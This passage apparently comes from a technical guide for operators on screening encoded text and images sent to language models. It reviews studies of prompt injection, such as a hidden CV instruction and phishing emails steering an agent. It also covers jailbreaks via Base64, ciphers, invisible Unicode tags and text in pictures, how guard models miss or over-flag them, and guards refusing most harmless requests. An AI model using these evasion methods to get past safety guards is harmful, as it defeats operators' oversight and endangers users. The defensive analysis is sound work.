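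Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on lost accuracy in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to release. Their evidence is limited because all the models come from one company and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. At most, it justifies giving elaborate ciphers lower priority when screening inputs to a weak model. Neither study measured pictures of plain text, which a model can read without decoding instructions. Pixtral gave more harmful answers to pictures than to typed requests, so an operator has no reason to assume that using an image puts the attacker at any disadvantage.

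### Instructions hidden in documents and images

The person who sends the input is the attacker in all of these tests, but the victim in indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

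David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and user data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

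The risk grows when the model is an agent, which can act through tools such as email or a web browser. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes phishing emails that persuade an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware. Web searches can also bring in hostile instructions. The agencies say that strong controls on input can "partially mitigate" many common risks, and they recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including tool calls.

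These passages are about text in documents, emails and web pages, but a model that reads words in pictures can receive the same instructions through a scanned CV, a screenshot or an image on a web page. Zhang, Guan and colleagues regard the attack in their channel experiment as the image version of the same idea. A text-only filter for planted instructions would not receive the words in a picture, just as their text-only guards did not. But the researchers did not test planted instructions, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

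For this threat, the harm from a gap in screening depends on what the model is allowed to do, since it has no reason to refuse an ordinary request such as forwarding a file. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. An assistant that can only summarise a scanned letter might produce a false summary, while one that can also send email might pass the letter to a stranger. He favours fixed limits on the system's actions over reliance on filters, and recommends that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. A model that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools.

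An operator can test for this safely with a harmless instruction, such as one telling the model to include a particular word in its summary. The operator plants the instruction in a typed document, a scan of the same document and an image on a web page, then counts how often the model follows it and how often the filter flags it. As harmless examples, the test should also include the same files without the instruction, and documents that only quote one, such as a security training handout. The six agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before putting them into service. David C advises logging the model's tool calls after launch, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

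## Choose how to screen encoded text

When the main model can read an encoding that its guard cannot, the operator can block encoded text, decode the text and check the result, normalise unusual characters, or let everything through and check the answer. A general-purpose service usually does best with a combination. It can normalise and decode a copy of each message for the guard, then check the answer too, because no decoder recognises every encoding. Blocking encoded text outright suits a service whose users have no reason to send it.

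| Policy | Steps | Cost | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Detect the encoded form and refuse the message | Almost no computing | A developer's access token | An encoding the detector does not recognise |
| Decode and check | Find encoded strings, decode them, send both versions to the guard | Under a millisecond for Base64, more for ciphers | A malware sample whose decoded commands look dangerous | A nested or home-made encoding |
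| Normalise | Replace or remove unusual characters, send the result to the guard | Very little computing | Text in a language that needs those characters | Base64 and ciphers, which use ordinary characters |
| Let through and check the answer | Send the message to the model and classify what it writes | A full answer from the model, even if the service then blocks it | A harmless explanation of a malicious script | An answer that is itself encoded |

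### Block encoded text by counting characters per token

A pattern rule is the simplest way to block encoded text, but each pattern covers only some encodings. The 40-character rule would miss a message in ROT13, for example, because the spaces between words break it into short runs. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that detects several encodings with one measurement, the average number of characters per token.

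The filter relies on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for the model. Developers build a typical tokenizer by repeatedly merging the character sequences that occur most often in a large collection of text, so many common words become single tokens. Encoded strings are rare in such collections, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces. The filter divides the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens and flags the message if the result falls below a threshold.

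Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the plain passage into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters per token. They then encode the passage with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, here three. The encoded passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so the filter passes the plain passage and flags the encoded one. The check adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenize the message anyway.

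A larger test used about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, each encoded in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which swaps some letters for digits. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter distinguished plain prompts from encoded ones with 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy with three other tokenizers was between 99.7% and 99.9%, with thresholds from 2.69 to 2.81, so an operator that changes tokenizer has to set the threshold again.

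### How many false alarms the filter could raise

About 84% of the prompts in that test were encoded, so a program that flagged everything would have been 84% accurate. Accuracy also combines misses and false alarms in one figure. Zychlinski and Kainan do not publish a false-alarm rate, but their counts allow an upper bound:

- The test set had 19,816 plain prompts and 101,844 encoded ones, 121,660 in total.
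- An accuracy of 99.8% leaves 0.2% of these wrong, or about 243 prompts.
- If all 243 were plain prompts that the filter flagged, the false-alarm rate would be 243 out of 19,816, or 1.2%.

This bound is derived rather than published, and rounding in the 99.8% could raise it to about 1.5%. The true rate was probably lower. When the researchers compared the plain prompts with an equal number of Base64 prompts, accuracy was 99.6%, so the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.8%. In a large service, even a 0.8% rate would affect many people, with 8,000 false alarms per million plain messages.

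The bound applies only to plain English prompts like those in the test. Flagging a harmless Base64 message counted as a correct detection, because the filter's task was to recognise encoding. If the filter were used to block prompts, it would refuse nearly all legitimate encoded text, and the 99.8% would not reflect any of those refusals. The researchers also chose each threshold to fit the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Because they had only one number to adjust, this probably inflated the result only slightly.

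The plain prompts came from seven collections on subjects such as a video game, science exhibits and ethical dilemmas, and none of the collections consisted of program code or machine data. DNA sequences, dense code and logs full of hashes are likely to split into short tokens too, and some may fall below the threshold. An operator can easily check this by running the tokenizer over harmless messages from its own service.

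The filter had trouble telling Chinese and Arabic text from encoded English because both have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore added a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which often splits one Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens. It splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six, for example. Decoding these tokens one at a time produces more characters than the original text had, whereas for English and its encoded forms the number stays the same. The filter can use this difference to recognise Chinese and Arabic and exempt them. The researchers did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, which a service that exempts these scripts may miss. They also report no results for other languages that use Latin letters, such as Turkish or Vietnamese.

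A short encoded string inside a long ordinary message may not lower the average enough to trigger the filter. The proposed remedy is to measure a few tokens at a time, moving along the message. Zychlinski and Kainan show one example with groups of five tokens but give no error rates for this version. It would probably raise more false alarms, since a 500-token message contains 496 overlapping groups of five and a single surname or product code might trigger the filter.

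These weaknesses matter less if a flag only sends the message on to a decoder. A false alarm then uses a little computing time, and the user doesn't notice it.

### Decode the text and check what it contains

Decoding lets the guard classify an encoded string by its content. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same encodings. One of its Base64 strings hides an order to ignore previous instructions, and another contains "Hello World". A block on Base64 would reject both, but a guard that receives the decoded text can distinguish them.

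*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much decoding improves the detection of harmful prompts written in Base64. The software looks for Base64 in the prompt, decodes it, marks it as decoded, and passes the result to a small classifier. In a test on 100 harmful Base64 prompts, the classifier detected 7% without decoding and all of them with decoding. The whole preparation step took less than 0.1 milliseconds, so processing time gives operators little reason not to decode Base64.

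Finding the strings to decode is harder. Ahmed and colleagues define Base64 as any four consecutive characters from the Base64 table, and by that definition almost every English sentence contains some. For example, the word "data" decodes to three bytes, the middle one of which is not valid text. A decoder that acted on every match would therefore fill the guard's input with meaningless characters. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a more cautious rule, used in software that looks for personal details in web traffic. The software decodes a string only if it fits a strict pattern and the result is mostly printable text, and it keeps the original in case the string was not encoded.

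The cautious rule would work well for much of what developers send. A hash fits the pattern, but its decoded bytes are almost never readable text, so the software would leave it alone. The header of an access token does decode to readable text, which the guard can then check and allow. The decoder has to recognise the Base64 variant that these tokens use, which replaces the plus sign and the slash with a hyphen and an underscore.

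Ahmed and colleagues' results provide little evidence about false alarms on encoded text. Their 15,000 harmless prompts were questions, writing tasks and requests for coding help or advice, and the researchers do not describe any as encoded. Their figures for plain text are also hard to reconcile. They report that about 5% of the main classifier's flags were wrong at the normal threshold of 0.25, but also that no harmless test prompt scored above 0.027.

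### Whether a guard learns the harm or the disguise

Ciphers take more work than Base64, because the decoder may have to try several keys. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) placed a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3. The decoder first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, which attackers have used to get past English-trained guards, and if so translates it into English. Otherwise it tries the possible Caesar shifts until a language detector recognises English. The guard itself took 333 milliseconds, to which the Base64 step added 0.2 milliseconds and the Caesar step 37.

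The complete system raised the share of disguised requests blocked, compared with Llama Guard 3 alone, from 2.55% to 98.74% for Base64, from 4.84% to 84.91% for the Caesar cipher, and from 32.73% to 76.33% for Zulu. Yang and colleagues had also trained the guard further on examples of the attacks, so these gains do not come from decoding alone.

They separated the two changes by testing each on all ten attack types in their study, only three of which were disguises that the decoder handles:

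| System | Share of attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% |
| With the decoder | 76.23% |
| With further training | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

The decoder on its own added 18.58 points. If all of that gain came from the three disguises, the decoder raised the block rate for them by about 62 points on average, which is strong evidence that decoding works. After the further training, the decoder added less than two points.

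The trained guard must therefore have blocked most disguised prompts without decoding them. Each attack type made up a tenth of the test, so even if the guard blocked every prompt of the other seven types, it had to block at least 74% of the disguised ones to reach 92.31%. It may have learned to read the disguised prompts, or to treat anything in Base64 or Zulu as unsafe, since every prompt in its further training was labeled "unsafe". The test could not distinguish these explanations because its 2,000 harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. If the second explanation is correct, the guard would also block harmless Base64 and ordinary messages in Zulu. An operator that trains a guard on encoded attacks should include harmless text in the same encodings and languages in both the training and test sets.

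### Where decoding fails

Yang and colleagues' software passes the whole prompt to the Base64 decoder, so it would probably miss an encoded string in the middle of an ordinary sentence. It also stops after one successful decoding. AWS gives the example of text encoded in ROT13, then hexadecimal, then Base64, and a single pass would reveal only the hexadecimal.

Software that scans program packages for malware faces the same problem. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a decoder that searches the code for obfuscation it can reverse, decodes it, and searches again, because one layer may hide another. It stops when it finds nothing more to decode or reaches a fixed limit. A language-model service needs a limit too, or an attacker could use up its computing time with very deep nesting, but it will not read any text nested deeper than the limit.

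Repeated decoding does not help when the software has no decoder for the encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that an input scanner for AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, caught several kinds of unusual character but missed instructions in Base64 and in the percent codes of web addresses. The paper recommends a decoding step for each but did not test combinations such as compressed data inside Base64. A cipher that a user makes up and explains to the model in the same message is even harder to screen, because the decoder would have to follow the explanation.

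Decoding can also create false alarms. For example, a guard may flag a security analyst's malware sample once it can read the commands. The guard should receive the user's question with the decoded text, which may help it distinguish a request to explain an attack from a request to carry one out. It may still flag a harmless request because the decoded content is dangerous.

An operator also has to decide how to handle text that looks encoded but cannot be decoded. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a system that protects AI agents from planted instructions. It scores how heavily a computer command is disguised and holds those with a medium or high score until the user approves them. This makes sense when the user may be the victim of a command planted by an outsider. It would not protect against a user who disguised the request, because that user would approve it.

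### Normalise unusual characters

Normalising text replaces different forms of a character with a single standard one. Unicode's standard procedure turns mathematical bold letters and full-width letters (wide Latin letters for use beside Chinese and Japanese characters) into ordinary ones. It does not change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, because they are different letters, so the operator needs a separate table for those. The operator also needs a separate rule for invisible characters.

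Tests show where normalisation could help guards screen encoded text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues sent two guards 100 harmful requests in 19 encodings, along with 100 harmless requests on the same themes. Both guards missed nearly all the harmful requests written in ciphers, but did better, though unevenly, on text with unusual characters. Several numbers in this table were calculated from the published difference between each guard's two block rates.

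| Form of the text | Llama Guard 3, harmful blocked | Llama Guard 3, harmless blocked | WildGuard, harmful blocked | WildGuard, harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Zero-width characters | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 53 | 0 | Not reported |

The researchers did not test normalisation, but if it restored the text completely, each guard should perform roughly as it does on plain text. For full-width letters, Llama Guard 3 would then block 98 harmful requests instead of 85, and only 23 harmless ones instead of 53. For look-alike letters, WildGuard would block 24 more harmful requests but also 22 more harmless ones, because it raises more false alarms on plain text than on look-alike letters. The harmless requests in this test share their themes with harmful ones, so false-alarm rates on everyday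 messages should be lower.

Normalisation does less damage if the service applies it only to the guard's copy and sends the original to the main model. Persian text then keeps the joiners that correct spelling requires. The guard's copy may still be slightly wrong, and a table that replaces look-alike characters could turn a Russian sentence into nonsense. The service can limit this by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix two alphabets, but the guard would then miss a word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

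Deleting characters from the guard's separate copy of a message creates a risk. Unicode's invisible tag characters correspond to ordinary letters and digits, so someone can write a message in them. If the service removes them only from the guard's copy, the model receives a message that the guard doesn't. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' test, neither guard blocked any of the 100 harmful requests written in tags. Instead of deleting tags, the service should convert them to the characters they represent. The flag of England emoji also contains tags, but converting them would add only the harmless letters "gbeng" to the guard's copy.

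A guard that handles unusual characters well may still raise false alarms on ordinary text. The AP2 scanner caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters and full-width letters without a decoding step. In a test on 50 invented harmless texts, including product descriptions and shop policies, its false alarms were mostly on Hebrew policy text, blocks of code that mentioned payments, and tutorials with numbered steps. The scanner's rules about wording caused these false alarms, so normalising the characters would not fix them.

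### Let the text through and check the answer

AWS recommends against trying to decode everything. Attackers can nest encodings or mix encoded pieces into normal sentences, and AWS argues that detecting every variation in real time would take too much computing. It also expects false alarms on product codes and code samples. Its Bedrock service instead offers three settings that customers can combine.

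The customer can **check the answers** by letting encoded text reach the model and applying the guardrail's content rules to what the model writes. The guardrail does not need to decode the input, because a model that has decoded a question will usually answer in ordinary language. Developers who paste tokens or hashes are unaffected unless the answer breaks a rule. But the model has to write an answer before the service can reject it, so the customer loses the saving from stopping a request early.

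**Block requests for encoded answers.** A user can try to get past an answer check by asking the model to reply in Base64. AWS's filter for prompt attacks looks for such requests. Blocking them would probably also stop some legitimate ones, such as a teacher asking for a sentence in Morse code or a developer asking for an icon as Base64. If a user has been writing in a cipher, the model might also reply in it without being asked, and the guardrail would then have to detect the encoding in the answer.

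**A customer can ban encodings outright** by describing encoded content as a forbidden topic. The guardrail applies the ban to inputs, answers or both. The ban can cover all encodings or just one, such as Morse code in AWS's example. AWS suggests this setting for high-security environments. Because the customer writes the definition in words, it is hard to predict whether the guardrail will treat a hash or a part number as encoded, so the customer should test both.

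All of this is AWS's account of its own product, and it publishes no error rates for any of the settings. Its reasons for not decoding everything are sound, but they don't rule out decoding the few common encodings that take little compute to decode. Its claim that answer checks work for every input encoding needs independent evidence, which belongs in the discussion of whether to judge the input or the whole exchange. AWS's own post already describes one exception to that claim. Encoded answers can escape the check, which is why the second setting exists.

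### Combine the policies

An operator can combine the policies in the following order, which puts the cheap steps first and holds a message back only if the guard objects to its content or the main model can read a form that the guard cannot:

1. Make a copy of the message for the guard and normalise its characters.
2. Decode any string in the copy that fits a strict pattern and produces readable text, and repeat up to a fixed limit.
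3. Send the guard the original message and the decoded copy together.
4. If the message still looks encoded after step 2, apply a rule based on whether the main model can read that form.
5. If the message passes both the guard and this rule, send the original to the main model and check the answer.

For example, a developer might paste an expired access token and ask why a login failed. The decoder reveals the user's details and an expiry date, the guard finds nothing harmful, and the model can explain the problem. A log with 60 hashes also passes, because the main model cannot decode a hash either. A message in a home-made cipher falls under the rule in step 4. If tests show that the main model cannot read such ciphers, the operator can let the message through. If the model can read them, the operator may ask the user to send the text in plain language. This is a small inconvenience for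 a puzzle fan, and it lets the guard check an attacker's message if the attacker complies.

A narrow service can skip most of these steps. A hotel booking assistant has little need for Base64 and could refuse it, as long as its detector ignores booking references and the zero-width joiners in guests' messages.

### Encoding outside material as a defence

Encoding can also protect a model from indirect prompt injection, as in Microsoft's Spotlighting feature, which encodes outside documents in Base64. The model can still decode a document but is less likely to treat a sentence in it as an instruction.

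In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) measured both the protection and its drawbacks for legitimate users. They planted 50 kinds of instruction in emails, tables, news articles and programming questions, and counted how often the model followed them. With GPT-4o, encoding the material in Base64 reduced the success rate from 12.0% to 1.9% for emails, from 36.8% to 1.4% for tables, and from 26.0% to 5.7% for articles. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the material was much less effective, with success rates of 7.2%, 24.3% and 14.1% respectively.

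The same encoding made the models much worse at some ordinary tasks. The researchers encoded the material for nine standard tests, and three of them show the range:

| Test | Model | Plain | Base64 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-4 | 83.0 | 44.6 | 77.2 |
| School mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | GPT-4o | 53.1 | 5.2 | 52.0 |
| Summaries of chat conversations (SamSum) | GPT-4o | 41.3 | 35.9 | 39.2 |

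Summaries degraded least of the three, perhaps because a summary can still be useful with a few decoding errors, while one wrong digit ruins a calculation. A service that mostly summarises emails might accept the loss, but one that works with figures from outside documents probably could not.

The last column shows the researchers' remedy. They give the model the material in plain text, in Base64 and in a Caesar cipher, and collect an answer for each. For labelling tasks, they add up each label's probabilities across the three versions. For writing tasks, they ask the model to produce a final answer from the three. With GPT-4o, this mixture restored most of the lost performance and reduced attack success to 1.5% or less in every category. On the news articles, it cost 3.46 times as much as using no defence, compared with 1.31 times for Base64 alone.

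Both models date from the first half of 2024. Newer models decode better, so they may lose less performance on ordinary tasks, but a model that reads Base64 as easily as English might also follow instructions in it more readily. An operator has to test its current model for both effects, using its own documents and harmless planted instructions. The operator should also screen outside material before encoding it, so that the guard receives plain text.

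## Choose how to screen images

A program can decode a Base64 string into the exact original text, but a picture has no original text to recover. Text-recognition software can transcribe any words in a picture, but some pictures show something dangerous without words. Others are a concern only in combination with the user's question. For example, "How do I hide the taste of this in a drink?" is an ordinary question when the picture shows vitamin powder but alarming when it shows sleeping pills. An operator has five main options for screening images.

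| Option | What it catches | Delay and legibility | Uses it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept no images | Everything sent as an image | No cost | All image tasks, including those with no text substitute |
| Limit images to some users or tasks | Nothing directly, but fewer people can try | No cost to permitted users | New or anonymous users, and tasks off the list |
| Extract the words and screen them as text | Harmful requests written legibly | One text-recognition pass per image; the picture stays intact | Few, unless the model receives only the words |
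| Alter the image | Some faint or finely tuned content | Little delay, but small print suffers | Reading labels, receipts and dense tables |
| Use a multimodal guard | Harmful words and scenes, and some combinations | Often under a second; the picture stays intact | Harmless images or questions that resemble harmful ones |

### Refuse images or limit them

Refusing all images stops every attack that arrives as a picture, but it also prevents tasks that users cannot do any other way and shuts out many blind users. To work, the ban must cover every route by which a picture can reach the model. A service that removes its upload button but still accepts scanned PDFs, or lets an agent open web pages, loses legitimate uses and remains exposed to some of the attacks.

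A service can instead accept images only from some users, such as customers with a contract or people whose accounts are at least a few months old. Attackers then have more to lose if the operator closes their accounts after repeated attempts. This does little to prevent indirect prompt injection, because a trusted employee may upload a stranger's scanned CV without knowing that it contains malicious instructions. It also excludes a new user who urgently needs help reading a medicine label.

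Limiting what users can ask the model to do with an image often harms legitimate users less. If the service supplies the instruction, such as "list the date, supplier and total", and gives the user nowhere to type, nobody can pair a harmful question with a harmless image. The image may still contain instructions, so the operator should also withhold tools such as email while the model reads it.

### Extract the words

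A text-only guard can screen the text in an image if the service transcribes it first. The service runs text recognition on the image, processes the transcript like typed text, including Base64 decoding, and sends it to the guard with the user's message. This suits a service that already has a good text guard and receives images that are mostly documents.

The method depends on the recogniser reading at least as well as the main model. A recogniser can miss or misread handwriting, rotated lines and unusual fonts that the model may still read correctly. The service can close this gap by giving the main model only the transcript, so that the guard and the model process the same words. The user then loses the rest of the picture, and perhaps also the layout that shows which number in a table is the total.

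A transcript can also make a harmless picture look worse. A photograph of a museum display about a war may produce a paragraph about explosives, and without the display case in view, the guard has less evidence that the text is harmless. Pictures with no words produce an empty transcript, so the service must either check them another way or leave them unscreened.

### Alter the image

A service can shrink, compress or blur an image before the model receives it. This may remove faint text or slight pixel changes that an attacker has tuned to affect a model. It does little against a harmful request in large, clear type, and any alteration strong enough to make that request unreadable would do the same to most harmless documents.

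The service should make any changes to an image, such as resizing it, before the guard checks it. Resizing can make some details disappear and others more visible, so a guard that checks the original may miss details that are visible in the smaller copy the model receives. Shrinking an image affects small print first. If a service halves the width and height of a receipt, digits that were 12 pixels tall become 6 pixels tall, and an 8 may look like a 3.

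A more drastic alteration replaces the picture with a description. In ECSO, a published defence, the main model answers first and then judges its own answer. If it judges the answer harmful, ECSO has it describe the picture, discards the picture, and asks for a safe answer based on the description. This can take four calls to the model instead of one. The description may also leave out details the user wanted, such as a number.

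Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested ECSO on two open models, using requests disguised as code or formal logic with an unrelated picture attached. Changes in the rate of harmful answers ranged from −7 to +4 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. When they gave ECSO the undisguised request, which no real service would have, the rate fell by 8 to 38 points. A buyer should therefore ask whether a defence received the disguised or the undisguised text when its developers tested it. The harm in this test was in the text, so the results do not show how well ECSO handles a harmful picture.

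### What a picture adds to a guard's judgement

A multimodal guard checks the picture and the text together. In the earlier comparison, GuardReasoner-VL handled requests in pictures as well as it handled typed ones, but each picture contained the whole request. A guard may do worse when the harmful content is in the text and the picture is harmless.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that control robots. GPT-4o planned 300 harmless and 300 harmful household tasks for a robot in a simulated home. The researchers disguised the harmful instructions with five known jailbreak methods, which changed the wording but not the pictures. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a multimodal guard, checked either the instruction or the finished plan, once from the text alone and once with the robot's view of the room added.

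| What the guard checked | Harmless tasks flagged | Attacks not flagged | Attacks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, text only | 2.68% | 40.00% | 20.10% |
| Instruction with picture | 1.67% | 54.46% | 28.55% |
| Plan, text only | 21.67% | 44.42% | 21.18% |
| Plan with picture | 11.71% | 66.11% | 34.11% |

Every version of the guard gave some protection, compared with the 47.74% of attacks that ended in harm in the simulator without one. With the picture added, the plan check blocked about 10 fewer harmless tasks in 100, and the robot completed 57.86% of harmless tasks instead of 53.00%, compared with 64.77% with no guard. But the check also let through about 22 more attacks in 100. Adding the picture to the instruction check was a worse tradeoff, because it blocked one fewer harmless task in 100 and let through 14 more attacks in 100.

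The text-only check on the instruction had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the check on the plan with the picture. An operator whose guard stops too many harmless plans might therefore benefit more from checking the instruction instead than from adding an image to the plan check. This also saves time, because the service can reject a request before the main model plans anything.

Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects biases the guard towards a verdict of "safe". They found the same pattern in a second guard, EMBGuard, but did not test the explanation. The picture may instead have simply made both guards more lenient, in which case a higher threshold on the text-only check might have had a similar effect. The published rates cover only one setting for each guard, which is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

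The researchers recommend giving the text more weight or cross-checking the two kinds of input. One way to do that is to run the guard twice, on the text alone and on the text with the picture, and flag the request if either run finds a problem. The researchers did not test this combination, but for the instruction check, the false-alarm rate would be at most 4.35%, the sum of the two rates, and the guard would miss no more than 40% of the attacks. All versions of these two guards took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per task, so a second call is practical for most services.

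### Whether guards react to the picture or the wording

Harmless questions can resemble attacks. Someone might photograph a yoga pose or a knitting pattern and ask for the steps to copy it, and many published image attacks also ask for steps to do whatever the picture shows. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this wording affects 15 models used as guards. It paired instructions common in known attacks with harmless pictures from a general test of image understanding. The instructions and pictures didn't ask for anything harmful, either separately or together.

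Another test replaced the picture in each harmful image request with a blank white one of the same size. This removed the harmful content, so a sound guard should have passed every request. The table shows both tests alongside two others from the benchmark, one with ordinary questions about harmless pictures and one, FigStep, with forbidden requests written inside pictures. The figures for ordinary questions are calculated from the published accuracy.

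| Guard | Ordinary questions, flagged | Attack-like wording, flagged | Blank pictures, flagged | FigStep attacks, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 37% | 0% | 99% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1% | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3% | 3% | 0% | 77% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 21% | 74% | 0% | 95% |
| MultiGuard | 0% | 84% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 93% | 79% | 99% | 93% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 are general-purpose models prompted to act as guards. Both allowed nearly all ordinary questions but flagged many more when the wording resembled an attack. MiMo-V2.5's flagging rate was lower for audio and video, and averaged 15% across all three kinds of input.

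A buyer who tested MultiGuard only on ordinary questions and on FigStep would find no errors. Yet it flagged 84% of harmless pictures when attack-like wording accompanied them, and 79% of blank ones. Much of its perfect score on FigStep may therefore come from recognising the usual wording of such attacks, which an attacker could change. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caught 93% of the FigStep attacks but also flagged 93% of ordinary questions, so its catch rate is almost no evidence that it can tell the two apart.

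The wording hardly affected OmniGuard-7B, but the guard missed nearly a quarter of the FigStep attacks. When attackers also scrambled the words inside the picture, it caught only 9%, compared with 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the guards had trouble with requests whose text and picture were harmless separately but harmful together, like the question about sleeping pills. They caught 39% of these on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71% and OmniGuard-7B caught 8%.

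Training a model further as a guard can improve its results on some tests while hiding a rise in other false alarms. The researchers trained Qwen3-Omni-30B on examples from their collection that were not in the test set. Its catch rate on FigStep rose from 78% to 97%, and its false alarms on ordinary image questions fell from 12% to zero. But it flagged 47% of the harmless pictures with attack-like wording, up from 25%, and 49% of the blank pictures, up from 19%. An operator can easily check for this by adding blank pictures and harmless requests for instructions to its own tests.

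### Why these rates cannot be compared directly

Llama Guard 3 Vision stopped 11.71% of harmless household tasks after reading a robot's plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37% of harmless pictures when the researchers had chosen the wording to provoke a mistake. These figures don't show which guard raises fewer false alarms, because neither took the other's test.

The choice of test can affect a guard's rate more than the choice of guard. Llama Guard's rate with the picture was 1.67% when it checked the instruction and 11.71% when it checked the plan. Gemini's was 2% on ordinary questions and 37% on attack-like ones. In the comparison by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, GuardReasoner-VL's rate on ordinary requests was 11%, but the images were pictures of typed sentences, so this figure can't be used to predict how the guard would treat holiday photographs.

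The rates on attack-like wording are most useful for finding a weakness in a guard. They do not show how many customers a service would turn away, because few people phrase their questions that way. To choose between guards, an operator has to run all of them on the same harmless images, with the questions its own users ask.

### Safety that comes from refusing harmless requests

A low rate of harmful answers is not enough to recommend a defence, because a service could achieve it by refusing every request. RoboSafe, which checks every action just before the robot carries it out, had the lowest miss rate in the robot benchmark, at 7.24% of attacks. But it also intervened in 91% of the harmless tasks, and the robot completed only 11.33% of those tasks. The checks took almost 23 seconds per task.

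Zhang, Guan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in SAGE, a defence that wraps the user's message in instructions to analyse it for safety before answering. They attached an unrelated picture to each request and measured harmful answers on one set of prompts and refusals on another set of 100 harmless ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, SAGE cut harmful answers to requests disguised as code from 54% to 2%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 74%. With SAGE, three Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

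The same defence had a different effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmful answers to requests disguised as formal logic fell from 38% to 3%, and refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 63% to 23%. An operator therefore cannot assume that a defence's results on one model, good or bad, will hold on another.

The picture alone caused many of the refusals. With no defence, the five commercial models refused 3% to 20% of the harmless requests as plain text and 20% to 79% with the unrelated picture attached. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the picture raised refusals from 20% to 79%, and adding SAGE raised them to 93%. An operator that receives complaints about refused images should first test the main model without the guard, because a more lenient guard would not fix refusals that come from the main model. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because these harmless prompts match the themes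 of harmful ones.

### False alarms that an attacker causes

An attacker who wants a service to fail can also exploit the guard's false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who makes very slight changes to harmless pictures and publishes them on the web. Other people download the pictures and use them in normal requests, for instance to edit a landscape or ask what a sign says. The guard flags the picture as unsafe and the service refuses the request, even though the user can't see anything unusual in the image.

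The attack works because many guards block a whole request when the picture alone seems dangerous, regardless of the accompanying question. A stricter threshold probably makes the attack easier, because the attacker needs to alter a harmless picture less before the guard flags it. In tests on four guards, each guard flagged between 76% and 86% of the pictures that researchers had altered to trigger it. The guards had flagged almost none of these pictures before the changes.

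An attacker could also choose which category the altered pictures triggered. Llama Guard 3 Vision classified about 80% of one set as violent crime. An operator that automatically suspends accounts for serious violations could therefore suspend the attacker's victims.

Altering uploaded images gives only partial protection. When the attacker made smaller changes to the images, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against Llama Guard 3 Vision. Compression reduced this to 71.2%, blurring to 67.0% and a simple smoothing filter to 61.4%. Each step also makes small print in legitimate users' images harder to read.

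The attack has two important limits. The researchers had full access to each guard's internal workings, which anyone can get if the developer publishes the model. Pictures altered for one guard also rarely affected another, with success rates between 0.7% and 3.7%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the guards process images.

A service could use that second limit by sending flagged images to another guard of a different design and blocking only those that both flag. This would delay only flagged images and should clear most of the altered ones. However, it would also let through any harmful image that either guard misses, and an attacker with access to both guards might find changes that affect both. This approach suits services where wrongly blocking an image does real harm and where the main model seldom gives harmful answers without a guard.

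### An invoice reader and a photograph describer

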